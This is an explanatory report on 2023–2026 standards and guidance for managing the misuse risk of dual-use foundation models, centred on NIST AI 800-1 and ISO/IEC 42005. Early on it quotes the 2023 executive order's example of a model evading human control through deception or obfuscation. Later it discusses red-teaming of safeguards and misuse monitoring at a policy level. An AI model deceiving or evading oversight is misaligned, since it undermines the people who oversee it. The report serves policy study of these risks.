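# Early standards and government guidance on the misuse risk of dual-use foundation models

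## What guidance and standards are, and how drafts reveal readiness

Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and an industry association have been writing guidance for developers on the misuse of powerful general-purpose AI models. The guidance covers how to find, measure and reduce the risk that someone will use a model to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer networks. The most complete public attempt is NIST AI 800-1, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. NIST published a first draft in July 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up for this work, produced the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

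The questions that drafts like these leave open, and the objections readers raise, give some idea of whether anyone could yet write a standard that an outsider can check.

### Dual-use foundation models and the 2023 order

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and then put to many uses, such as the large language models behind chatbots. "Dual-use" is an older label for technology with both peaceful and harmful applications. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the combined term a legal definition in October 2023. Under that definition, a dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, and works across a wide range of contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It also performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the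 economy, or public health and safety, or could easily be modified to do so.

Biden gave three examples of such danger:

- The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
- It evades human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

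Evasion of control differs from the other two because it needs no malicious user. NIST's drafts deal with deliberate misuse, so they mostly leave it aside. The definition also covers models that developers release with safeguards against dangerous use, because it is based on the model's underlying capability.

The order also gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to establish guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". These were to include guidance on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. AI 800-1 grew out of that instruction. The guidelines were to be voluntary, but a separate clause required companies to report their red-team results to the government, and those results were to be measured against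 NIST's guidance once it existed.

### Four kinds of document

Government guidance is the simplest kind to produce. One agency writes a draft, invites comments from anybody, and decides what to change without a ballot. For the second draft of AI 800-1, people could comment by emailing NIST, and every comment could be released under the Freedom of Information Act. The U.S. AI Safety Institute called its guidelines voluntary and offered its practices as examples that organisations could follow as they deemed appropriate and proportionate, which makes it hard to fail to comply.

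An issue brief from an industry association goes through even less procedure. The relevant publisher here is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Its member companies and staff can write a brief, consult whom they like and publish when they are satisfied. The main reason to read these briefs is that they can draw on testing experience that outsiders have not seen. Briefs have no legal force, but the member companies would be subject to any rule later based on them.

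A consensus standard takes far longer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies, under the procedural rules in their Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026). A new project first goes to a ballot, which lasts twelve weeks by default. It needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, and four or five of them must also supply experts. Those experts write a working draft, acting in a personal capacity rather than as national delegates. The committee then circulates a draft for at least eight weeks and must respond to every comment. Once the chair judges that consensus exists, all national bodies have twelve weeks to vote on an "enquiry draft". It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.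 If the text still needs technical changes, a final six-week vote usually follows. With an eight-week comment period and a final vote, the process takes 38 weeks of voting and commenting, plus drafting time.

Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and the chair judges whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. Members of the public comment through their national body, not directly to the committee. According to ISO, the national body shows the enquiry draft to as many national stakeholders as it can and bases its vote on their comments. The finished standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires compliance. If it contains requirements, an auditor can check whether a company meets them.

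A European harmonised standard also has legal effect. EU legislators have used such standards since 1985, when, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, the "New Approach" limited legislation to essentials and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Their joint committee, JTC 21, does the drafting. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, experts apply to join through their national standards body, and Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft. National members comment and vote on the draft. If it passes, they must adopt it unaltered as a national standard, a condition printed on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on logging.

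A standard gains legal effect only at the last step, when the Commission reviews the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning it is treated as compliant unless an authority proves otherwise. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to support the Act, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. The two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard only on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, so following it gave companies no presumption of conformity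 for the first three months.

An international standard does not automatically become a harmonised one. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management systems, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match those of the EU AI Act and asked for a new standard.

None of this yet covers the misuse of general-purpose models. The Act allows for such standards, since the presumption of conformity in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* applies to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. But the ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards all concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a code of practice, which is voluntary and carries no presumption of conformity.

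### The basic terms of risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, where risk combines the harm's probability and its size. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, though the definition does not require this. By that measure, a very unlikely epidemic can outweigh a great deal of everyday fraud. The institute also stressed that the risk depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, as well as on the model.

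Marginal risk is the risk with the model available minus the risk from the same people using the tools they already have. The result depends on the baseline. A new model may look alarming compared with a library but seem to add almost nothing compared with a rival's model released the month before. If each new model is compared only with other recent models, a series of releases could each pass while the total risk rises.

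A harmful project also usually involves a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Suppose an attack needs three independent steps, with chances of success of 50, 10 and 10 per cent. The whole attack then succeeds one time in 200. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to one in 100. The risk has doubled, but it has risen by only half a percentage point. A standard would have to specify which figure counts, because people could otherwise choose the one that suits their view.

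A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release. It is fixed in advance so that nobody can move it after seeing the result. It is easy to confuse with a computing threshold, such as the one in Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Secretary set other conditions. Companies can count operations but can't measure risk in a comparable way, so the institute suggested that developers might leave a "margin of safety", a buffer for errors in their estimates.

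An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. In one of the institute's examples, novices use an assistant to write instructions for a complex task, and an expert grades the instructions. In another, participants troubleshoot laboratory procedures with a model's advice. The institute argued that for many tasks, testing the person and the model together is the only way to get a directly meaningful result, because the work does not split neatly into human and machine parts.

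Such studies are hard to run with enough participants to be useful. If 10 of 50 novices succeed with web search alone and 15 of 50 succeed with web search plus a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. With groups this small, the standard error of that difference is nearly nine points, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

### Five signs of readiness

ISO and IEC have official categories for subjects that are not ready for a full standard. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a committee can study an emerging technology as a "preliminary work item", which lapses after 24 months if it has not progressed. If a subject is still under development, the committee can publish a Technical Specification instead of an International Standard, and competing specifications may exist side by side. Government guidance has no such categories, so a reader has to judge readiness from the text and the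 comments, and five signs help with this.

One sign of readiness is stable terms. If a definition changes between drafts, or two agencies use a word differently, a company cannot tell whether a rule applies to it. "Foundation model" had no settled meaning from the start. In a report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, used it as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model", while acknowledging that the AI community used the term more broadly and without the minimum of tens of billions of parameters.

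It is also uncertain whether different teams can repeat a test and get roughly the same answer. Biden's order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", which were still an aspiration in 2023. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) still listed immature evaluation among the reasons AI is hard to standardise, along with its dependence on data and its stochastic behaviour (the same input can produce different outputs). Results also depend on whether testers give the model tools or only written questions, and whether they use expert or automated graders. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautioned that automated graders can introduce errors of their own.

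Repeatable results are of little use unless they also predict real harm, and this is probably the hardest sign of readiness to satisfy. The institute warned that cheap initial tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. Tests can also understate the danger, because a real attacker may have more time, money and knowledge than the testers did. Cyber tests are likely to become predictive sooner than biology tests, because testers can attack a real computer system with its owner's permission but cannot responsibly make a dangerous pathogen. In biology, they instead measure how far a model helps with a harmless substitute.

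A standard also needs agreed criteria for passing and failing. Without them, an auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test and recorded the result, but not whether the result was good enough. A document may recommend that developers set risk thresholds but let each developer choose its own.

The last sign of a draft's readiness is the kind of comments it receives. Readers who argue about sample sizes or the wording of a clause have accepted the project, unlike those who question whether marginal risk is the right measure or whether the developer should carry the duty at all. ISO and IEC filter for the first kind of comment by counting a national body's vote against an enquiry draft only if technical comments come with it. NIST's open invitation has no such filter, so its comment files are untidy but reveal more about whether readers accept the project.

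### Where the method can mislead

A draft may change or stall for reasons unrelated to the science. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records the clearest case, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the same month the second draft of AI 800-1 came out. A lack of new drafts after that date could mean that the problems were too hard, that the new administration had other priorities, or both. The date of the first draft is equally weak evidence of readiness, since a 270-day deadline requires a document whether or not the field is ready for one. A draft's wording is better evidence than its timing, though officials can also change the wording for political reasons.

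Comments also need some discounting, because they come from people who have a stake in the outcome and the time to write. A developer that calls a test immature may be right, but it may also want to avoid paying for the test.

Some drafting is less public. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed on 27 November 2026 for more openness about how the standards organisations develop harmonised standards for AI. When outsiders cannot follow the arguments, the final text may show no sign of a dispute that NIST's process would have made public.

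A standard can be finished before the measurements behind it are mature. EN 18286, for example, covers how a provider organises, documents and controls its work, and a committee can agree on that while the tests remain unsettled.

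## General AI risk and impact-assessment standards, 2023 to 2025

The first general standards for AI risk also dealt mostly with how an organisation runs and records its work. NIST, ISO and IEC wrote them for organisations of any size and for nearly any AI system. Anyone drafting rules on the misuse of powerful models has to decide whether to build on these standards or start afresh.

### The framework and the first two ISO/IEC standards

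NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and roles, and "map" covers the system's context and the people it could affect. "Measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk it would tolerate, so two companies could apply the framework to the same system and reach opposite decisions.

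On 26 July 2024 NIST added a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, covering systems that generate text, images or code. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. Two are close to the subject of AI 800-1: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and lower barriers to cyberattack, including through automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. The profile also suggests about 200 actions, from which organisations choose according to their own goals and priorities. By mid-2024 NIST had named the main misuse risks in general guidance but had not set a level at which a model would fail.

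ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, came out in February 2023. According to AI Standards Hub's *Information technology* record, readers should use it with ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. An organisation using the standards first sets criteria for judging risk, then identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria and treats those that are too high.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. Misuse risk, as NIST uses the term, covers harm to anyone. If a developer's model made it possible to break into someone else's network, the developer might still lose very little money or reputation. Under ISO 31000, the harm to the victim counts only if the developer has made preventing it an objective, or if some other process includes it in the assessment.

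ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, contains requirements, so an auditor can certify a company against it. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, has also published a standard for the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that risk management is only one component of such a system. A certified company must also have a process for assessing how its AI systems affect people and society, and ISO/IEC 42005 describes what that process could look like.

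### How ISO/IEC 42005 came about

SC 42 began work on ISO/IEC 42005 on 9 August 2022, according to the *Information technology* project page of DIN, the German standards body. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost four months later. National bodies received the enquiry draft in February 2024. The text was registered for formal approval on 18 October 2024, according to the standards catalogue Genorma. The final vote ran from 19 February to 16 April 2025, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 28 May 2025.

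A marked-up copy of the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) shows that the committee changed one heading from "Actual and potential impacts" to "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts". The committee may only have wanted consistent wording, but the new heading covers less. An assessor can list all the reasonably foreseeable impacts of a hiring tool, but has to guess which impacts qualify for a model whose users keep finding new uses for it.

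ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance. Its clauses on setting up the process use "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO's drafting language, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. The law firm CMS, in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, calls it a process standard that does not require certification, though the firm's summary often uses "must". A company can therefore be audited under ISO/IEC 42001 on whether it has an impact-assessment process, without anyone certifying the quality of a particular assessment.

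### The assessment, step by step

An AI system impact assessment is a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers how an AI system affects individuals, groups and societies. People often confuse it with a risk assessment. The trade association techUK explains in *Why consider AI system impact assessments* that an impact assessment identifies foreseeable effects, while a risk assessment concentrates on strategies for reducing them. The results of the impact assessment feed into the risk assessment, so a company's risk calculation can include harm to outsiders.

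The organisation first decides when to assess. ISO/IEC recommends doing so throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release. An organisation may use a short assessment to find out which systems need a full one. If it assesses only "high-risk" systems, it should write down what "high-risk" means. It should also consider a new assessment when something relevant changes, such as the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance or the law, and should complete it before making the change. This suits a product that changes in planned steps, but is harder to apply when users discover a new ability in a model that nobody has altered.

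The organisation next sets the scope of the assessment, which can cover a whole system or one component that users can operate directly. It should also describe its own role, for instance as a provider of data, models or finished products. It then assigns people to the work and gives them the resources and access to information they need.

The organisation also sets thresholds for "sensitive uses", which can have a significant adverse impact on people, and "restricted uses", which laws, company policies or contracts constrain. CMS lists legal requirements, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art as the grounds for setting these thresholds. Crossing one leads to further review or escalation to more senior staff. These thresholds concern what people do with a system, unlike the risk thresholds in misuse guidance, which may depend on what a model can do.

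Assessors then describe the system's functions and capabilities, its purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data, its algorithms and models, and the places and languages in which it will operate. They identify who is directly affected and who else has an interest, and list benefits and harms under headings such as fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. They should judge the size and likelihood of each impact.

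Two further fields cover system failures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". SC 42 took the definition of such misuse from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety in standards generally. The term means a use that the developer or provider did not intend, "but which can result from readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A typical example in product safety would be standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Criminals are not normally among a product's intended users, so an assessor who reads the definition literally, or who wants to avoid the subject, could cite it as a reason to leave them out. A careful assessor could still enter them under "unintended uses", which has no such limit. Under the definition's notes, its wording can also vary between fields.

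Finally, the assessors record measures against the harms, report the results, obtain approval and set dates for review. CMS notes that the approval procedure should specify who signs off and when outsiders must validate the work. The standard also includes a template for this process that organisations can adapt.

### A chatbot and the model beneath it

Suppose an electricity supplier builds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about bills and arranges payment plans, using a large language model rented from a developer. The supplier assesses its chatbot with a template, and the developer then tries to use the same template for the model.

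| Field | The chatbot | The base model |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model details | Partly; the supplier has to ask the developer | Yes; the developer knows these best |
| Purpose and intended uses | Bills and payment plans | Only a broad phrase or an open-ended list |
| Places and languages | One country, one website, two languages | Wherever customers deploy it |
| Affected parties | Customers, their households, call-centre staff | Potentially anyone who depends on software |
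| Benefits and harms | Shorter waits; wrong advice, leaked accounts, lost jobs | The developer can name them but not yet size them |
| Foreseeable misuse | A customer asks about a relative's account | Depends on what the model can do for an attacker |
| Measures | Identity checks, transfer to a person | Safeguards, with no agreed test of whether they are enough |
| Review | Before the chatbot gains a new power, such as issuing refunds | After any release, test or incident that reveals a new ability |

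The supplier can fill in nearly every field, and the exercise could improve the product. Staff might realise that customers in debt will ask what happens if they stop paying, and that a wrong answer could leave a household without heating. The supplier can use call records to see how often people ask this and estimate how likely the harm is. It can test the chatbot on a few hundred such questions and have trained staff check the answers.

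A developer completing an impact assessment first has trouble listing the model's intended uses, because it sells the same model to hospitals, schools, game studios and security firms. Most of the people affected are customers of those organizations. The list would still be incomplete if the developer added more examples.

A criminal group might want the model's help to find vulnerabilities in software that thousands of companies run. A programmer checking their own software needs the same ability, so the intended use and the misuse may look identical to the developer. The developer could fill in the field with "may assist with finding software vulnerabilities; likelihood possible; severity high", but a reader would know little more about the danger than before.

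A useful entry would need an experiment. The developer could give the model real programs with unpublished flaws and count how many it finds and can exploit. An uplift study could then compare skilled teams with and without the model. If a team found two serious flaws a month with its existing tools and six with the model, the entry would at least have a figure that others could dispute. Someone would still have to estimate how many criminal groups exist, what they want and how quickly software owners fix flaws.

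The supplier cannot solve this problem for the developer. If it makes the chatbot refuse everything except questions about electricity, the group will rent the base model directly or through another product. Every company that built on the model could assess its own product excellently, and they could still all miss what the model makes possible for someone with other plans. A test of hacking ability, in turn, would not reveal that the chatbot gives bad advice about debt. A general-purpose model therefore needs separate assessments of its uses and its capabilities. Unlike ISO/IEC 42005, the first draft of AI 800-1 was about misuse, as its title made clear, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute devoted a section to the challenges of mapping and measuring misuse risk.

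### Whether these standards are a sound base

Ziosi and colleagues make a good case for building on the process standards. They compared ISO and IEC risk standards with frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta each link dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions. The company frameworks are more specific about AI, but they often leave basic matters implicit, such as what the company means by risk, why it chose a given threshold and how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. Risk standards have dealt with such questions for decades in fields including medical devices and aviation.

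Their recommendations show what an extended standard might require. Developers would have to justify their thresholds and connect them to the severity and likelihood of harm. A developer that counts only marginal risk would have to state its baseline. Before testing, developers would also decide which results would lead them to proceed, add safeguards, stop development or withhold a model, and say who takes part in the decision. Even with imperfect tests, these requirements would make it much harder for a company to get an alarming result and then argue that the result was never meant to decide anything.

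The existing standards also have gaps that company frameworks partly fill. Ziosi and colleagues found that the main general risk standards do not explicitly address serious incident reporting, and that risk standards rarely include third-party testing. The standards are abstract, partly because they have to suit everyone. They are also slow to change: ISO reviews its standards every five years, so ISO/IEC 42005 would be due for review in 2030.

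The main objection to these documents is that they are so abstract that an organisation can follow all of them without measuring a single dangerous capability. Under ISO/IEC 42005, the organisation chooses the scope, the timing, the thresholds and the meaning of "high-risk". It can describe hacking as an unintended use, assign someone to monitor it and schedule a review. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would confirm that the management system meets the requirements, but customers might reasonably, but wrongly, take it as evidence that the model is safe.

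The process can still be useful, although the objection is correct about what conformity proves. Someone has to decide who can stop a release, what evidence they need and when to reassess, and these decisions can't be made by running a capability test. The standards look like a sound base for organising this work, but they mostly don't specify which tests to run or what results are acceptable, and adding more procedure won't fill that gap. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), likewise found significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it.

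### Later work on generative and frontier models

In June 2026, ISO's list of SC 42 projects contained none with frontier or general-purpose models in its title. The nearest was ISO/IEC TS 25568, guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems, which the committee is preparing as a Technical Specification, not a full International Standard. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), national bodies voted between 29 October 2024 and 22 January 2025 on whether to start the project. By June 2026 it had reached stage 30.20, at which the committee studies its first formal draft. Its stated scope covers the sources of risk, the people exposed to them, and guidance on analysis, treatment and controls, so it follows the pattern of ISO/IEC 23894.

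Standards for testing were at an earlier stage. In the same list, TS 42119-7, on red-teaming, and TS 42119-8, on assessing the quality of systems that turn a text prompt into a text answer, were both at stage 20.00, the start of preparatory work. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported that Singapore had proposed TS 42119-8 to standardise benchmarking and red-teaming, and that SC 42 considered it at a meeting in April with more than 250 experts. A common method would help make tests repeatable, but developers would still need some other basis for judging whether a model's hacking ability was acceptable.

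Another proposal, NP 26200, had broader aims for large language models, including test methods, performance criteria and risk management protocols. *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models*, a record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that the proposal vote closed on 9 December 2025. The proposal was absent from SC 42's list six months later, so it probably failed to win enough support, though committees sometimes merge or renumber projects.

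By June 2026, ISO had not yet published an amendment adding generative AI to SC 42's terminology standard, although the enquiry vote on it was complete. A project on what data AI incident reports should contain, which could help with one of the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found, was only at the start of preparatory work.

China has played a large part in general AI standardization, the field SC 42 covers. On 24 November 2026, its market regulator said China had led work on 29 foundational international AI standards and had nearly 400 registered experts, as Jiemian News (界面新闻) reported in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026). According to the headline, China also led the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI.

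The standards project closest to the misuse of frontier models is INCITS 594, a planned American framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI. It was still recruiting drafters in June 2026, when the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to help write it. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists advanced cyber and biological threats among those risks. INCITS, the ANSI-accredited committee in charge, develops consensus standards for information technology. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, said the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself".

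## The first NIST draft on misuse risk, July 2024

NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-1 on 26 July 2024, the deadline set by Executive Order 14110. Readers had until 9 September to comment, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts commented.

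The U.S. AI Safety Institute covered misuse that was already happening, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and emerging dangers, such as a new biological weapon developed with a model's help. It addressed most of its advice to the company that first develops a model, because that company has the most influence over what the model can do, who can use it and which safeguards it has.

### Four layers of advice

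The draft sets objectives, which are outcomes to aim for, such as managing misuse risk before deploying a model. For each objective, the draft suggests practices, and one practice for this objective is to use safeguards in proportion to the risk. Each practice comes with recommendations, which are details that often make it work. Here, one is to get reliable evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. The draft also describes documentation that a developer could show the public or chosen outsiders as evidence, which for this practice is a list of the safeguards with a summary of the test results.

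The draft lists seven objectives and 21 practices. A developer can replace a practice with one of its own if it explains why the replacement works at least as well. This flexibility is sensible in a young field, but it means that outsiders could readily check only the documentation.

The institute began many of its recommendations with "consider". It was firmer in four places:

- Developers should define a risk threshold for each threat profile (practice 2.1).
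- They should adjust or halt development until the risk of theft is within those thresholds (3.2).
- They should rely on red teams of outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" of the developer (4.2).
- They should deploy a model only where they have adequately managed the misuse risk (5.3).

All four were voluntary. The example of a criminal group that wants a model's help to find software vulnerabilities shows more clearly how much a developer would have to do to follow them.

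### From threat profile to threshold

The first objective is for developers to anticipate misuse before they build the model. They start by listing threat profiles, each of which names a worrying capability, the people who might use it and what they would do with it (1.1). For example, a profile might describe a group of ten people, two of them skilled hackers, that makes its money from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The capability would be finding and exploiting unknown flaws with little human help, and the task would be to break into as many companies as possible through software those companies share. The institute wanted the list to cover the "significant" ways of misusing a model and suggested asking outside experts to look for gaps, but it gave no method for deciding when the list is complete.

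The developer then assesses the impact of each profile compared with what the same people could do using other tools (1.2), which is in effect an estimate of marginal risk. If the group finds two serious flaws a month with its existing tools and six with the model, and each flaw lets it extort five companies, its victims rise from 10 to 30 a month. The developer should also estimate how often such groups will try, and consider defences outside the model. If automatic updates closed most flaws within hours, the four extra flaws might be of very little use to the group. The institute listed these factors but gave no formula for combining them.

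Developers should also forecast a planned model's capabilities from existing tests of similar models (1.3). For example, a developer whose previous model could exploit 8 of 100 flaws in a test might expect the next one to exploit between 15 and 40. When a forecast is this uncertain, the institute suggested considering periodic measurements of the model during development. It did not specify how often to measure, or how wide a forecast can be before it stops being useful.

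The second objective is planning, and its main practice is to decide how much misuse risk is unacceptable (2.1). For the criminal group, the threshold could be a number of extra victims, a sum of money or the probability of a very large attack. The institute did not specify a unit or a number. It told developers to weigh the model's benefits against the risk. In this example, software companies could use the same capability to find and fix their own flaws, but the institute did not say how many fixed flaws would offset one extra victim.

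Under the draft, developers should also refine their thresholds "continuously", for instance when they expect greater benefits from a model. A developer may have good reason to change a threshold, such as learning that a kind of attack does more damage than previously thought. But it could also raise its estimate of the benefits so that it can release a model on schedule despite an alarming test result. The draft suggests documenting the thresholds but doesn't mention recording earlier values, so an outsider might not notice the change. The draft also has no rule for adding up risks across profiles. A model could stay just below its separate thresholds for ransomware gangs, spies and terrorists, and the total risk might still be unacceptable.

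The other planning practice is a roadmap with security and safety goals, dates for reaching them, and steps to take if the risk rises before the protections are ready (2.2). Developers set the goals and the dates themselves.

### Theft, testing and release

The third objective concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The institute recommended that developers assess how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed, including an employee who helps from inside (3.1), and match their security to the risk (3.3). It pointed to existing government and international security standards but did not specify how much protection any given level of danger requires.

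The provision on halting comes between these two practices. Before building a model with greater capabilities of concern, a developer combines the estimated capabilities with the probability of theft and compares the result with its thresholds (3.2). Suppose the criminal group would do $500 million of damage with a stolen copy, and the developer estimates a 2 per cent chance of theft each year. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If the threshold were $5 million a year, the developer would have to adjust its plans or halt until it had halved the chance of theft.

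This is an unusually strong recommendation because it applies before the model exists. But it depends on a probability that the institute gave no method for estimating. If the head of security put the chance of theft at 0.5 per cent, the expected damage would be $2.5 million and work could continue. Both figures would be guesses, and the developer chooses between them. "Adjust" is also much weaker than "halt", and the institute did not say what adjustment would be enough.

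The fourth objective is measurement. Developers can measure a dangerous capability directly or through something safer or cheaper (4.1). For the criminal group, a developer might begin with simple hacking puzzles. Testing could stop if the model fails these, because it is then unlikely to succeed against real software. Otherwise, the model needs a more realistic and expensive test, because solving a puzzle does not prove that it can attack a real company. The developer can also compare the new model with a proxy model whose risks it already knows, and reuse the old results if the two perform similarly on many tests, though the institute did not define "similar".

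Two further recommendations under this practice guard against misleading results. Testers should check whether the test questions were in the model's training data, since the model may have memorised a flaw instead of finding it. They should also give the model the kind of tools an attacker would add, and account for any remaining difference between their effort and an attacker's.

Red teams then try to get past the safeguards (4.2). A developer should check that an "adequately resourced" red team can't misuse its model before concluding that the criminal group probably can't. It should set the team's goal in advance, give the team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and consider each level of access an attacker might get, from sending requests over the internet to holding the weights. It should also state how long the results will remain valid, because ways around safeguards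 become public over time.

The institute did not say how many people or weeks would be adequate. Four people working for three weeks put in 12 person-weeks, while the ten criminals could put in about 500 in a year. The developer could make up the difference by giving the red team extra access or dividing the task into easier parts, but the draft does not explain how to calculate how much help would be enough. The institute also did not propose a test of independence, so it is unclear whether a security firm that earns most of its income from one developer would qualify.

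Under the fifth objective, which covers release, a developer considers how each form of deployment would change the risk (5.1). If the group can only send requests to the developer's servers, the developer can watch for suspicious activity and close accounts. If the group can also fine-tune the model by training it further on the group's own data, it may be able to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. If the group can download the weights, the developer can't take them back. The institute did not rule out publishing weights, and noted in its appendix on safeguards that restricting them can hinder innovation and research.

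Developers should use safeguards in proportion to the risk, with reliable evidence that they work (5.2), and then deploy only where the risk is adequately managed (5.3). At a minimum, "adequately" means within the developer's own tolerance, which is the threshold from practice 2.1. The institute recommended considering a larger margin of safety for severe or uncertain risks but did not suggest how large. Depending on its tolerance, a developer might delay the model for months because of the criminal group or release it the next day, and it could say it followed the guidance either way.

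### After release

Under the sixth objective, developers should look for misuse and respond to it. They should monitor the channels through which people use the model (6.1) and prepare for incidents, possibly with drills (6.2). They should protect employees who report problems (6.3), promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test the model in good faith (6.4), and pay people who find weaknesses (6.5).

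Detecting the criminal group would be difficult because security professionals ask for the same kind of help. Suppose a model handles a million security-related conversations a month and the group has 100 of them. An automated filter that catches 90 per cent of the group's conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The institute therefore suggested tiers of detection, with cheap automated filters first and human reviewers afterwards. It set no detection rate, false-alarm rate or deadline for closing an account.

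Monitoring of this kind finds real cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covering seven kinds of harm, including cyber operations. A developer writing the threat profile today could draw on such cases instead of a hypothetical gang.

The last objective is transparency. Developers should publish regular reports on their tests and safeguards (7.1), share details with independent people who are free to criticise them publicly (7.2), and send verified cases of misuse to incident databases (7.3). A report that described exactly how the model found a flaw could help the criminal group, so developers should leave out whatever would endanger the public. The institute let developers judge what to leave out and define which misuse events to report, and it gave no deadline for reporting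 them.

### The obstacles the institute listed itself

Before setting out its objectives, the institute described seven scientific and methodological challenges in understanding misuse risk. Each one makes at least one practice harder to carry out, though the institute did not match them to particular practices.

| Challenge | Practices it undermines | Effect in the criminal group's case |
|---|---|---|
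| Models apply to many domains | Listing threat profiles (1.1) | The developer may overlook whole classes of target |
| Ability at one task may not carry over to another | Testing with proxy tasks and proxy models (4.1) | Puzzle scores may not predict attacks on real software |
| The effect of a model's scale is hard to predict | Forecasting (1.3); deciding whether to halt (3.2) | The forecast may be too wide to support a decision |
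| The link between capability and harm is unclear | Impact assessment (1.2); thresholds (2.1) | Nobody knows how many victims each extra flaw would produce |
| Methods for evaluating safeguards are immature | Safeguards (5.2); deployment decisions (5.3) | A filter that passes its tests may fail against the group |
| Expertise can be scarce | Consulting experts (1.1); independent red teams (4.2) | Suitable testers may already work for the developer |
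| Attackers are hard to imitate | Red-teaming (4.2) | The group has far more time than the testers |

All four firm provisions appear in the table. The institute was most definite about decisions, such as when to halt or release, where a developer has to turn uncertain measurements into a yes or a no. The unclear link between capability and harm is probably the most serious problem, since developers use the thresholds to decide both when to halt and when to release.

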